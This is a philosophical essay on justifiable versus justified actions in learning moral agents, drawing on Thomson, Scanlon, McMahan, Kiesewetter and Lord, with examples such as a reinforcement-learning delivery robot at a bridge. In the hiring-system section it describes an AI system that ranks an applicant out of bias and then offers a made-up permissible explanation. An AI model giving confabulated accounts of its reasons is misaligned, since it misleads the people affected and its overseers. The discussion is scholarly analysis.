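# Morally justifiable and morally justified actions in agents that learn

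## What "justifiable" and "justified" mean, and how they come apart

In moral philosophy, a reason for an action is a consideration that counts in favour of it. The facts of the situation may favour an action, whether or not the person acting has noticed them, or the considerations available to that person may favour it, even if they are incomplete. Usually both favour the same action. When a lifeguard sees a child struggling and swims out, the facts support the rescue and she is aware of them. The two kinds of support differ when someone is ignorant or lucky, and philosophers disagree about which kind makes an action justified.

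The same question arises in machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave towards people and how to build machines that behave that way. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) deliberately define a moral agent broadly, as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. A delivery robot qualifies, even if nobody would blame it for its actions.

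*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms in a footnote. An action is *morally justifiable*, or externally justified, exactly when the reasons there are favour it overall. It is *morally justified*, or internally justified, exactly when the reasons the agent has favour it overall. The distinction therefore depends heavily on what it means for an agent to have a reason.

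Let N be the set of all the reasons that bear on a choice, and let H be the subset of N that the agent has. Whether an action is justifiable depends on N, and whether it is justified depends on H. If H = N, which is the ideal that Baum and colleagues mention, the two verdicts must agree. If H leaves something out, the balance of reasons in H can differ from the balance in N in either direction, so an action can be justifiable without being justified, or justified without being justifiable. They conclude that an agent that learns good reasons will act in ways that are "not only morally justifiable but even morally justified". Such an agent's actions will be both, but the phrase is misleading because it suggests that being justified means being justifiable plus something more.

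### Reasons, permission and reward

The reasons in both definitions are *normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. A *motivating* reason is the consideration for which someone actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a British Chancellor (finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and an honest Chancellor may be motivated by that fact. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case she does what the normative reasons favour, but for a different reason.

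Since normative reasons are facts, a false belief cannot be one. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but it never happened, so it cannot count in favour of anything. Some philosophers would say that he had a "subjective" normative reason. Unless "normative reason" is stretched to include such cases, the footnote covers agents who miss some of the facts but not agents who get them wrong. A robot that abandons its work to rescue a floating log, because its camera classified the log as a person, has no normative reason that would make the rescue justified.

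An action is *permissible* if the agent may do it and *impermissible* if the agent must not. On the usual view, this depends on the relative strength of the reasons for and against the action. For example, you have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, you may tell it but need not. The footnote mentions only reasons that favour an action overall, so it is unclear whether an action that merely ties with its rival counts as justifiable.

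In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximizes its expected total reward. The agent does not need to represent why an action is good. Knoks and Slavkovik consider treating the reward itself as a reason but find that this does not work well. They argue that there are usually several reasons for and against an action, while the basic set-up supplies only one number, and that different kinds of reasons, such as promises and harms, cannot always be added up.

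### The bridge

Baum and colleagues explain their proposal with a small simulated grid world, where one narrow bridge crosses the water between a northern and a southern shore. The agent starts at a random spot on the northern shore and must deliver a package to a spot on the southern shore as fast as possible. People wander aimlessly and sometimes fall off the bridge. If the agent moves onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the agent helps. The agent can move in four directions, stay idle, or pull a person out of an adjacent square of water.

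This gives four situations. When nobody is on the bridge or in the water, the agent can continue its delivery. When somebody is drowning, it should stop its delivery and rescue them. When somebody is standing on the bridge in its way, it should wait. The hard situation is when one person is drowning and another blocks the only route to them, so the agent must either wait or risk pushing the second person into the water.

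Baum and colleagues introduce the word "justifiable" here. They propose setting aside the unanswered question of what is morally right in the hard case and requiring only that the action be morally justifiable. But their own definition probably doesn't allow this. If the balance of reasons determines what one ought to do, then asking whether the reasons overall favour the rescue is very nearly the same as asking whether the rescue is right. Their worked example takes a side, with a rule that ranks rescuing above waiting. They defend this ranking as intuitively convincing, and it may well be, but Dargasz (2025) points out in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that intuitions about the case shift with the likelihood of pushing the person off, the harm this would do, and the chance of reaching the swimmer in time.

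The two easier situations are enough to distinguish justifiable from justified actions, given two assumptions. First, the package contains medicine that somebody is waiting for, so there is a modest moral reason to hurry, and the agent has this reason throughout. Baum and colleagues instead treat the delivery as a purely practical goal. Second, the agent has a reason only if it registers the relevant fact and its decision procedure counts that fact in favour of some action. This is all that "recognises" means here.

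| | The reasons the agent has favour the action (justified) | The reasons the agent has do not favour it (not justified) |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasons there are favour the action (justifiable)** | A person is on the bridge. The agent recognises this as a reason to wait, and waits. | A person is on the bridge. The agent does not recognise this as a reason, but it waits anyway. |
| **The reasons there are do not favour it (not justifiable)** | A person is drowning where the agent's sensors cannot pick them up. It drives on with the medicine. | A person is drowning. The agent recognises this as a stronger reason than the delivery, but it drives on. |

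The agent that waits without recognising any reason to wait may have learned, by a quirk of its training, to idle whenever the square ahead is dark, and the person on the bridge casts a shadow. Its action is justifiable because the facts favour waiting. It is not justified, because the only reason the agent has is the reason to hurry, which counts against waiting. An observer would notice nothing wrong until a cloudy day, when there would be no shadow and the agent would not wait.

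The robot that drives past the hidden swimmer is in the opposite position. Its action is about as bad as an action in this world can be, but all the evidence it has supports that action. A human counterpart is Judith Thomson's case of the light switch, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. By an unforeseeable coincidence, flipping the switch in your own hallway will badly burn your neighbour. Relative to all the facts, you ought not to flip it. Relative to the facts you know, you may. One can accept both verdicts because they serve different purposes. Advisers and deliberators try to find out what all the facts support, while judgements about a person's rationality or guilt depend more on what that person knew. Separating the two verdicts also helps in deciding how to repair a robot. The one that missed the swimmer needs a better sensor, and changing its priorities would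 not help.

If the agent recognises the drowning person and still drives on, its action is neither justifiable nor justified. Baum and colleagues design their system to prevent this with a filter, which they call a shield, that removes actions that conflict with the obligations the agent has derived. The agent could therefore act this way only through a malfunction.

Dargasz describes another agent that is harder to classify. It encounters a person in the water but continues with its delivery, because it has not yet learned that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. On the stipulation above, this agent is justified because it does not have the reason. That is hard to accept, since failing to detect a swimmer behind a pillar seems quite different from registering the swimmer and giving the fact no weight. If registering the fact were enough for having the reason, this agent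 would be unjustified, while the agent with the weak sensors would still be justified. The footnote does not specify which reading is intended.

The formal part of the same paper is closer to the stipulated reading. The agent's reasons are the premises of rules it has learned, and the environment supplies the morally relevant facts as labels attached to each state. The model therefore cannot represent a swimmer whom the agent is unable to detect, unless the labels are incomplete. In practice, almost the entire gap between the two statuses comes from rules that the agent has not learned or has ranked badly. Because the agent starts with no rules, it at first has no moral reasons to act against, whatever it does to the people on the bridge. Acting in line with one's reasons is worth little when one has hardly any, so Baum and colleagues claim that the agent's actions become morally justified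 only provided that it learns good reasons.

### The jammed motor

Now suppose the agent recognises the person on the bridge as a reason to wait, but a drive motor jams just before that recognition can affect its movement. The agent stands still until the person has crossed. If the motor had been working, some other fault would have sent the agent straight across.

By the two definitions, the action is both justifiable and justified, because the reasons there are and the reasons the agent has both favour standing still. It belongs in the same cell of the table as the action of the agent that waited because of the person. Baum and colleagues' account of the bridge world gives the same result. An action there is morally justified if and only if it conforms with the obligations that follow from their example set of rules, and a robot with a jammed motor conforms with them. The corrupt Chancellor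 conforms too, if she knows what the tax will do for children's health but doesn't care.

An action can fit the reasons an agent has without being done for those reasons, and the footnote's definition requires only the fit. The paper's title, *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describes something more demanding, which some philosophers build into justification itself. Knoks and Slavkovik use "justified" in roughly that way. They class it with words such as "fitting" and "appropriate", which apply to how an agent responds to a situation and not merely to what it does. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, in their phrase, while someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not. By that standard, the agent with the jammed motor has not made a justified response.

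### Where the words shift

Usage varies even within one research group. Dargasz, a joint first author on the 2024 paper, wrote her master's thesis on the same architecture a year later, and there she favours the word "justifiable". She starts from a principle close to the one in the footnote, that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. She then gives two conditions that together are meant to be enough. The agent must have acquired sound moral reasoning, which means a comprehensive set of reasons with a plausible order of priority among them, and its behaviour must be strictly bound by the obligations it derives. On her account, an agent that has learned to put rescue first and pushes someone off the bridge on its way to a drowning person is arguably acting justifiably.

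Learning good reasons is the step that makes actions justified in the 2024 account and justifiable in the 2025 one. The two claims are compatible as long as the agent has every relevant reason, because then H = N and the words pick out the same actions. In the hidden swimmer case, they no longer do. A robot with impeccable rules but a poor camera can satisfy both of Dargasz's conditions and still leave someone to drown, which the facts plainly do not favour. Her conditions are enough for justifiability in the footnote's sense only if the agent also detects everything that matters.

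Other authors use "justifiable" with no reference to the machine's own reasons. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss opaque systems such as an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. They argue that the patients are owed a good normative reason for the ranking, and that the motivating reasons behind it don't matter. They compare this to how an appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to find out what actually moved the trial judge. This use is close to the footnote's external sense, except that people supply the justification and often justify a whole pattern of benefits and harms. The robot that stops for shadows could pass such a test on a sunny day, but it would presumably fail their separate requirement that a system be reliable if we are to trust it.

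The labels "internally" and "externally" justified are easy to confuse with a different distinction, between internal and external reasons. Baum and colleagues refer readers who want more detail on their labels to Stephen Finlay and Mark Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* (2008), but that entry is about whether normative reasons depend on the motivation of the person who has them. *Internalists* hold that they do. On the best-known version, someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of hers. For example, whether she has a reason to buy chocolate or strawberry ice cream depends on which she wants. *Externalists* hold that at least some reasons, perhaps including the reason not to order a genocide, apply to people regardless of what they want.

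Internalists and externalists can agree that there can be reasons for a person to act that she knows nothing about. Finlay and Schroeder take this as obvious, and an internalist can accept it because an action may serve a person's desires without her realising it. She can also be aware of a consideration that serves none of her desires, so whether she is aware of a consideration is a separate question from whether it serves her desires. Similar wording probably contributes to the confusion between the two. Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*, the classic text of the debate, opens with the sentence forms "A has a reason" and "There is a reason for A", which look just like the two halves of the footnote.

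The older debate over whether reasons depend on desires affects the definitions in one case. If reasons do depend on desires, and a delivery robot has none, then there are no normative reasons for it to do anything, so N is empty and neither word applies to its actions. Anyone who calls a robot's actions justifiable or justified in the footnote's sense therefore assumes either that some reasons hold regardless of desire or that the robot has something that can stand in for desires.

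## The view that the facts alone justify an action

On one view, whether an action is right depends only on whether it is morally justifiable. The facts of the situation determine what an agent may do, and the agent's beliefs and motives matter only in judging the agent. The robot that waits at the bridge because it has learned to idle in front of shadows therefore does what it ought to do, even though there is something wrong with the robot.

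### Thomson and Scanlon on motives

The main arguments for this view come from a dispute over the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual illustration involves two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that nearby civilians will die. The terror bomber sets out to kill civilians to break the enemy's will. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the tactical bomber acts permissibly, even if both kill the same number of people.

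Judith Thomson finds the doctrine very odd. Suppose a pilot asks us whether he may bomb a military facility that stands next to a children's hospital. If the doctrine were right, we would have to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, and he would have to examine his own intentions to find out. Thomson thinks he needs to know about the facility, the hospital and the war, and that his state of mind is irrelevant. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, quotes her verdict, "What a queer performance this would be!", before arguing against it.

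Scanlon's half of *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a symposium with Jonathan Dancy, discusses another of Thomson's cases. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will end both his pain and his life. His doctor dislikes him and enjoys giving him the drug. Her motive is a serious moral fault, but it would be strange to make the patient wait until a kinder doctor comes on duty. *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007), a blog post, describes a general in much the same position. If she discovers that she wants the civilians dead, nobody benefits from her having a lieutenant with better motives press the button instead.

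Scanlon also explains why motives seem relevant when they are not. People use moral principles to decide what to do, and they use the same principles afterwards to assess how somebody decided. If you break a promise to make money, we might say afterwards that you were wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason, which describes a flaw in your reasoning. But the act was wrong because you had promised, whatever you were thinking. If you had asked beforehand why you shouldn't break the promise, "because you would be aiming at your own profit" would have been a poor answer.

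This lets Scanlon condemn terror bombing without considering the attackers' state of mind. The rules of war, as he reconstructs them, allow deadly force only for a military objective, and only if the attackers take care to limit civilian deaths and keep them in proportion to that objective. Destroying a munitions plant is a military objective, but frightening the public by killing civilians is not, so a raid that can only do the latter is unjustified whatever the attackers intend. A raid that destroys the plant and also demoralizes the country is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

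Scanlon rules out an action only if there are decisive reasons against it, so he allows an action when the reasons for it and for the alternative are equally strong. The footnote by Baum and colleagues left this case unclear.

Thomson extends the argument from motives to beliefs. In her example, Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may give it to her ("surely yes"), because she needs it to live. Nothing Alfred is aware of supports the act, so it is justifiable without being justified. On Thomson's view, this is a reason to think badly of Alfred, but no reason for him to withhold the cure.

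### McMahan's objections

McMahan replies that someone who sincerely wants to know what is permissible has usually not settled on an intention yet, so she has none to find by looking inward. The terror bomber, who has settled on one, can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and McMahan answers that he may not. This reply shows that the question makes sense, but not that the bombing itself is impermissible. Thomson can agree that causing terror doesn't justify the bombing and still hold that the military target does.

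McMahan's reply about Alfred is a stronger objection. He accepts several senses of "permissible", relative to the agent's beliefs, to the agent's evidence, and to the facts, and he thinks all of them have a proper place in moral thought. If he is right, "surely yes" answers only one of the questions we might ask about Alfred. Thomson would need an argument beyond the example to show that the other senses are really judgements about agents.

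Scanlon later offered an argument that would help her with motives, though not with beliefs. McMahan reports it in discussing Scanlon's position, which Scanlon (2008) develops at book length in *Moral Dimensions*. The argument is that asking what is permissible means asking which available options one may choose, and people cannot choose what to see as a reason. Suppose a woman saves a man she hates, only because his death would leave her political rival a large inheritance to spend on a campaign. She can choose whether to save him, but she can't simply choose to be moved by his need.

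McMahan thinks this argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a man could save a stranger with a trivial sacrifice but would gain nothing by it. The only reason to save her is that she will otherwise suffer a great harm, and he doesn't see the force of that reason. Since he must act with some aim, and he cannot choose this one, it seems that he cannot choose to save her. By Scanlon's principle, he would then have no duty to do so. McMahan concludes that we can expect people to deliberate until they see the force of such a reason and then to act on it. He may be right about people, but his objection doesn't affect the argument from the pilot's question, which doesn't rely on a claim about what people can choose.

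Even McMahan gives motives little weight when somebody else makes the decision. He describes a commander who has good reason to destroy a military facility, despite the hospital beside it, and who can send either of two pilots. One has the right motive but would probably miss or be shot down. The other would almost certainly hit the target, but he would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital. McMahan believes the second pilot would act impermissibly and that the commander may send him anyway.

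### The kidney queue

A hospital that uses an automated system to rank patients is in a position rather like the commander's, and Babic and colleagues doubt that machines have readily discernible motives to worry about. They criticize software that is meant to explain opaque models. One such program, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a bank's refusal to give Steve a loan, and fits a simple linear model that gives the same result for him. The bank can then tell Steve how much more income he would have needed. But the simple model for another applicant, Stacey, would have different coefficients, so neither model describes what the original one is doing. Babic and colleagues conclude that such software is supposed to provide a motivating reason but actually provides a rationalization.

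They argue that trust doesn't depend on such explanations anyway. Millions of people trust paracetamol, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, because regulators have approved it and clinical trials support its use. Understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust either. A simple, transparent program for allocating organs might weigh all the proper factors but cut a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less. They say we can trust a model without being able to explain it if it is reliable and its decisions have a good ethical justification.

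Their main example is a queue of 100 people who need a kidney. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30, and otherwise in good health. Fifty are white, aged 51 to 60, and in poor health. The program gives places 1 to 50 to the white patients and places 51 to 100 to the Black patients. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57 and wants to know why. A justification would have to appeal to factors such as his need, the transplant's chance of success, how well he would cope with surgery, and how many years of good health he could expect, and it would have to respect the principle that race should never count. It is hard to see how any combination of these factors could put Tom in place 57.

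Babic and colleagues then consider a version of the case in which the places are assigned by a lottery that gives everyone the same chance. One could argue that Tom's place is then justifiable, however unequal the result. They think a lottery would normally be a bad way to allocate organs, though it might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency. They leave open whether a justification should depend on the process, the outcome or both.

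This matters more than they acknowledge. The queue is identical in the two versions, so if the verdict differs, it depends on how the program produced the queue. (In practice, nobody would believe that a lottery produced it, since a fair draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10^29 attempts.) A defender of the facts-alone view can count the process among the relevant facts. But the influence of race on the ranking is about as close as a program comes to having a motive, and by counting it as relevant, the defender agrees that Tom is entitled to ask about it.

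### Appeals and bribes

Babic and colleagues' comparison with appeals courts has a similar problem. In many American federal appeals, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and look only for legal errors. Different legal arguments can support the same decision, and a soundly argued decision stands even if the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police. But when a model outputs only a ranking, there are no reasons to review until people supply them.

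In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, which they say would be relevant to an appeals judge. They call the case extreme and don't discuss it further, but it is puzzling on their account, because if the stated reasons are sound, the bribe seems to be just another fact about what moved the judge.

There are at least two ways to explain the exception. First, appeals judges accept the trial court's findings of fact, so a bribe may have corrupted the part of the case that nobody will examine again. Second, the bribe may wrong the losing party directly. Scanlon describes someone who confides her campaign plans to a close friend, unaware that the friend intends to run for the same post. The friend ought to stop her. The basic wrong is letting her go on talking under a false impression, and the friend's intention matters only because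 it makes the impression false. People who go to court similarly rely on the judge not having been bribed. Both explanations are compatible with the facts-alone view, but they make an agent's motives relevant surprisingly often. Tom could use either if he suspected that the program had counted his race.

### The hiring system

Baum, Köhl and Schmidt demand much more of a machine in *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* (2017), where "CI" stands for computational intelligence. They call a system fully trustworthy only if it does its task competently and for permissible reasons, can explain its actions by the reasons for which it acted, and explains them accurately. They begin with Kant's merchant, whose fear for his reputation keeps him from ever cheating his customers. His customers can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy, because he would be honest only as long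 as honesty served his interests.

Their main example is a bank's hiring system that ranks a young Black woman last. The system reports that she lacks relevant work experience. If her lack of experience led to the ranking, she can see that the decision was permissible. But the system may have ranked her last because of a bias against people of colour and produced this explanation afterwards. In that case the explanation only makes the decision look permissible, and she has reason to trust the system less.

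Baum, Köhl and Schmidt conclude that the system doesn't deserve trust, and that whether its action is permissible depends on the reasons for which it acted. Thomson and Scanlon need to resist only the second conclusion. Suppose the woman does lack experience that the job requires, and any fair ranking would have put her last. Thomson and Scanlon could say that her place on the list is correct and that the bank should still get rid of the system.

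The two papers on machines agree more than one might expect. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt propose a component called a Confabulator, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs to suggest intelligible reasons that would fit them. They say that any accurate suggestion would be pure luck, which is close to what Babic and colleagues say about LIME. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt would therefore add an Extractor, which recovers what actually drove the decision, and a Matchmaker, which searches for an intelligible explanation equivalent to what the Extractor recovers. They had not built any of these, and they admit in a footnote that one would also have to trust the components. Babic and colleagues think that the search for motivating reasons in complex models is doomed, and that we can do without such reasons.

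### When the inputs change

Defenders of the facts-alone view reply to the hiring case that reliability and outside review serve the purpose that permissible reasons were supposed to serve. A biased system will eventually rank a well-qualified Black applicant below a worse-qualified white one, and an auditor who compares enough rankings should notice. If the system would never do this, whoever applied, its bias would not affect anyone's ranking.

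However, an auditor sees only the cases that have come up. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt illustrate this problem with a program that is supposed to sort numbers from smallest to largest. If every list it receives happens to run from largest to smallest, a program that merely reverses lists will give correct results. It turns 9, 6, 2 into 2, 6, 9, and a million more lists of this kind would not reveal the fault. But it turns 3, 5, 0 into 0, 5, 3. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the reversing program gets five of them wrong.

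The bank's system could fail in the same way. Suppose that, by chance, all the Black applicants recruited in its first year lack the required experience and all the white applicants have it. A system that ranks applicants by race alone separates the qualified from the unqualified perfectly. The next year the bank advertises more widely, experienced Black applicants apply, and the system ranks them last. McMahan's commander could ignore his pilot's motive because the facility and the hospital stood side by side. If they had been a mile apart, the pilot would have chosen which one to bomb based on his motive.

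An auditor can do better by varying the cases, for example by giving the system invented applications that differ only in race. Such tests need no access to the system's inner workings. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) implies a similar test when it raises the suspicion that its trained agents, which help a shorter agent, would behave much the same if that agent were gone. But someone has to think of the right variation, or the fault may go unnoticed until it harms someone. The best guide to which variations to try is knowing what the system responds to.

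So reliability can replace permissible reasons as a basis for trust only if it extends to conditions that have not arisen yet, and a good record under the old conditions is weak evidence of that. On trust, Baum, Köhl and Schmidt have the stronger argument, although permissible reasons don't guarantee good behaviour either. A robot that waits because it recognises people will still fail in fog if its camera does. None of this affects the claim about individual acts. The errors in the second year's rankings don't make the first year's wrong, just as the reversing program's early answers remain correct.

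### What learning adds

If the facts alone justify an action, learning can make justifiable acts more frequent, but it doesn't make any single act more justified. Suppose a robot encounters a person on the bridge a hundred times. Before training, it waits 60 times because of the shadows. After training, it recognises people and waits 99 times. Pushing 39 fewer people into the water is an excellent reason to train the robot, but each of the 60 earlier waits was as right as any of the later ones.

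In their work on the bridge world, Baum and colleagues object that agents trained with a moral reward act without an explicit justification, and they see a similar advantage for their learned rules over a shield that programmers write by hand. On the facts-alone view, that advantage is practical, because explicit reasons make an agent easier to check and correct. If the reward-trained agent or the hand-written shield led to the same actions as the learned rules, those actions would be just as justified.

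Dargasz bases the justifiability of her agent's actions on sound moral reasoning. If the facts alone justify an action, such reasoning is only a good reason to expect that an agent will do what the facts require. The robot that cannot detect the swimmer then acts wrongly when it drives on with the medicine, even if nobody is to blame for its error.

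## The view that justification depends on the reasons an agent has

Many philosophers think that the robot that drives past the hidden swimmer does nothing wrong. In their view, what it ought to do depends on the facts available to it, and none of those counted against driving on. This view is called *perspectivism*, and its rival, the facts-alone view, is called *objectivism*. Scanlon agrees with Thomson that motives don't affect what is permissible, but he disagrees with her about ignorance. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) lists him among the perspectivists because he thinks you may flip the light switch that will burn your neighbour if you couldn't have known what it would do.

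Perspectivists disagree about whether an agent's obligations depend on what the agent believes or on the evidence available to the agent. In *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) defends the evidence version, because the belief version lets people escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth. For example, a factory owner could escape an obligation to make repairs by not believing the safety reports on his desk.

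The evidence version also has an uncomfortable result. Kiesewetter imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. All her evidence indicates that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Perspectivists say that she ought to give A, the treatment that will kill him. Objectivists disagree, but they can add that if she gives A she has still done her best, because she tried to do what the facts support, formed a justified belief about what that was, and had terrible luck.

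### The three drugs

Frank Jackson devised a case in which a doctor, Jill, can't even try to do what all the facts support. Her patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

Suppose that relief is worth 90, a complete cure 100, and death −1000. For simplicity, suppose also that drug A is certain to bring relief. Jill's evidence doesn't favour B over C, so each has a probability of 0.5 of being the cure. B and C therefore each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450.

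| | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Drug B** | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| **Drug C** | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Drug A is better than either gamble by 540, and any responsible doctor would choose it. But the best drug is whichever of B and C is the cure. So Jill can be certain, before she acts, that the drug she ought to choose on her evidence is not the best one given all the facts.

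In Baum and colleagues' terms, giving drug A is justified but not justifiable. Giving the cure would be justifiable but not justified, and giving the lethal drug would be neither. Jill has no option that is both, although she has made no mistake about medicine or morality. An agent in her position wouldn't have one either, however good the reasons it had learned.

*The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reports the values that Michael Zimmerman uses for the same case, which are 40 for relief, 50 for a cure and −100 for death. Each gamble is then worth −25, so the safe drug still has the highest expected value. The choice of numbers does affect how sure Jill would have to be before a gamble became reasonable. If p is the probability that B is the cure, B's expected value on the first set of numbers is 100p − 1000(1 − p), which exceeds 90 only if p is above about 99.1%. On Zimmerman's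 numbers, the threshold is about 93.3%. A doctor who was 95% sure that B was the cure should therefore choose A on the first set and B on the second.

Zimmerman bases a general theory on this case, the Prospective View, which says that you ought to choose the option with the greatest expectable value, given your evidence. As Smith sets out his argument, the "ought" of morality is the one that concerns a conscientious person, who never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug A. But according to objectivism, doing so is certain to be wrong, so Zimmerman concludes that objectivism is false.

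Kiesewetter is also a perspectivist, but in his 2018 paper he objects to defining the view in terms of value. That definition assumes that morality always requires us to maximize something, which a Kantian, for example, need not accept. He instead defines perspectivism as the view that an agent's obligations depend only on the reasons available to that agent. In these terms, Jill has a strong reason not to give B or C, because on her evidence each is as likely to kill John as to cure him.

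### Whether reasons must be able to guide

Jackson's case also supports a more general argument, that the reasons which determine what someone ought to do must be able to guide that person. Kiesewetter's version, in his 2011 paper, starts from the premise that a rational person who answers the question "What ought I to do?" forms an intention that matches the answer. Suppose that Jill is an objectivist. She knows that she ought to give whichever drug is the cure and that giving A would mean not giving the cure, so she must conclude that she ought not to give A. If she acts on that conclusion by choosing B or C, she takes a 50% risk of killing someone in order to treat a skin complaint. Kiesewetter concludes that objectivism would misguide her, which is worse than giving her no guidance.

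Errol Lord gives a different version in his book *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018). Way sets it out in steps in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*. If certain reasons make it the case that you ought to do something, then you can do it for those reasons. You can do it for those reasons only if you have them. So the reasons that determine what you ought to do are reasons you have. The first premise resembles the thesis that you have a reason to do something only if you can act for that reason. According to Robertson in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, this thesis has long had broad appeal.

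Lord defends his premise by claiming that an obligation can't guide action if nobody could deserve credit for fulfilling it. If Thomson is right about the light switch, you ought to leave it alone. But you have no idea why, so you could comply only by stumbling around in the dark for no good reason, and you would deserve no credit for that.

Way replies with a case he and Daniel Whiting devised. A doctor's patient has a painful and fatal disease. One drug would cure it and another would only relieve the pain. The doctor can't give the cure, but she doesn't know this, and her evidence suggests that she can. She gives the painkiller because it will relieve the pain. Way thinks she ought to give it, since it is the only treatment she can give. But she hardly deserves credit, because she believes she is passing up a cure. Lord answers that she deserves partial credit for caring about the patient's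 pain. Way finds this unconvincing, because if we can't have an obligation to do something idiotic, it is hard to see how we could have one to do something grossly indifferent.

Way seems right about this, but his case weakens Lord's argument more than it weakens perspectivism. The case relies on what the agent is able to do, which many perspectivists treat as relevant whether or not the agent knows it. Kiesewetter doesn't mention credit in his argument about Jill.

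However, perspectivists face a problem about advice. Suppose a pharmacist knows that C is the cure and tells Jill, "You ought to give C." Relative to the evidence Jill has at that point, she ought to give A, so the pharmacist's excellent advice seems false. Kiesewetter's solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available when she acts. By then, the pharmacist will have told her that C is the cure, so his advice is true. If she can't hear him, or has good grounds to distrust him, she ought to give A. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because the available evidence includes whatever she would take into account if she reasoned properly. If she suspects that somebody in the room knows the answer, she shouldn't settle on A yet. On the first set of numbers, finding out which drug is the cure would raise the expected value from 90 to 100, so asking is worthwhile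 if it reduces that value by less than 10.

Timing matters in the same way for an agent that learns from correction. If somebody corrects the robot after it has driven on, the correction can change what it ought to do on its next trip, but not what it ought to have done on this one.

### What it takes to have a reason

In a review of *The Importance of Being Rational*, Núñez (2020) summarizes Lord's account of what it takes to have a reason. To have a reason for an action, an agent must be in a position both to know the relevant fact and to manifest knowledge of how to use it as a reason for that action.

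You are in a position to know something, roughly, if you could come to know it without a significant change in your epistemic situation. Another review of the book, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, gives the example of a kettle boiling within earshot, which you are normally in a position to know. You know how to use a fact if you are disposed to act on it when it favours the action and you are in a position to know it. A tourist who hears a siren but has no idea that it means she should leave the building meets the first condition but not the second. Neither condition requires much theoretical sophistication. Lord allows that even toddlers and pets can see considerations as favouring some actions over others, although they may lack the concept of a reason.

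Dargasz's agent registers a person in the water but has not learned that this is a reason to attempt a rescue. On Lord's account, the agent doesn't have the reason, because it doesn't know how to use the fact. Kiesewetter's later paper suggests the opposite. He assumes that knowing a fact is enough to make it part of your evidence, and he argues that your obligations depend on the reasons your evidence contains. If registering the person counts as knowing that someone is there, the agent already has the reason to rescue and fails to respond to it.

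On Lord's account, an agent that learns a rule about swimmers gains a reason and with it a new obligation, whereas on Kiesewetter's it becomes able to respond to an obligation it already had. Kiesewetter's account seems better here, because Lord's implies that an agent that cares about nothing has very few moral obligations. But Lord can reply that a reason can't guide an agent that has no way of using it, which is the thought that made perspectivism attractive.

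Kiesewetter also borrows Jonathan Dancy's idea of an "epistemic filter". A fact out of an agent's reach is only a *potential* reason, and it becomes an actual reason once the agent can access it. If Kiesewetter is right, the hidden swimmer gives the robot no reason at all, and every reason there is for an agent is available to it. The two statuses in the footnote by Baum and colleagues would then largely coincide. Their distinction fits better with Lord's view that there are reasons an agent doesn't have, but that these don't affect what it ought to do.

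Kiesewetter notes that Derek Parfit and Mark Schroeder recognise a subjective sense of "ought" based on *apparent* reasons, which are the reasons you would have if your relevant beliefs were true. The robot that mistakes a floating log for a person has an apparent reason to rescue it. However, Kiesewetter thinks of evidence as a body of facts, and the robot has some relevant facts. Its camera shows something the size and shape of a person, and things that look like that usually are people. These facts are real reasons to go and look, so the evidence version of perspectivism can justify the attempted rescue without treating a false belief as a reason.

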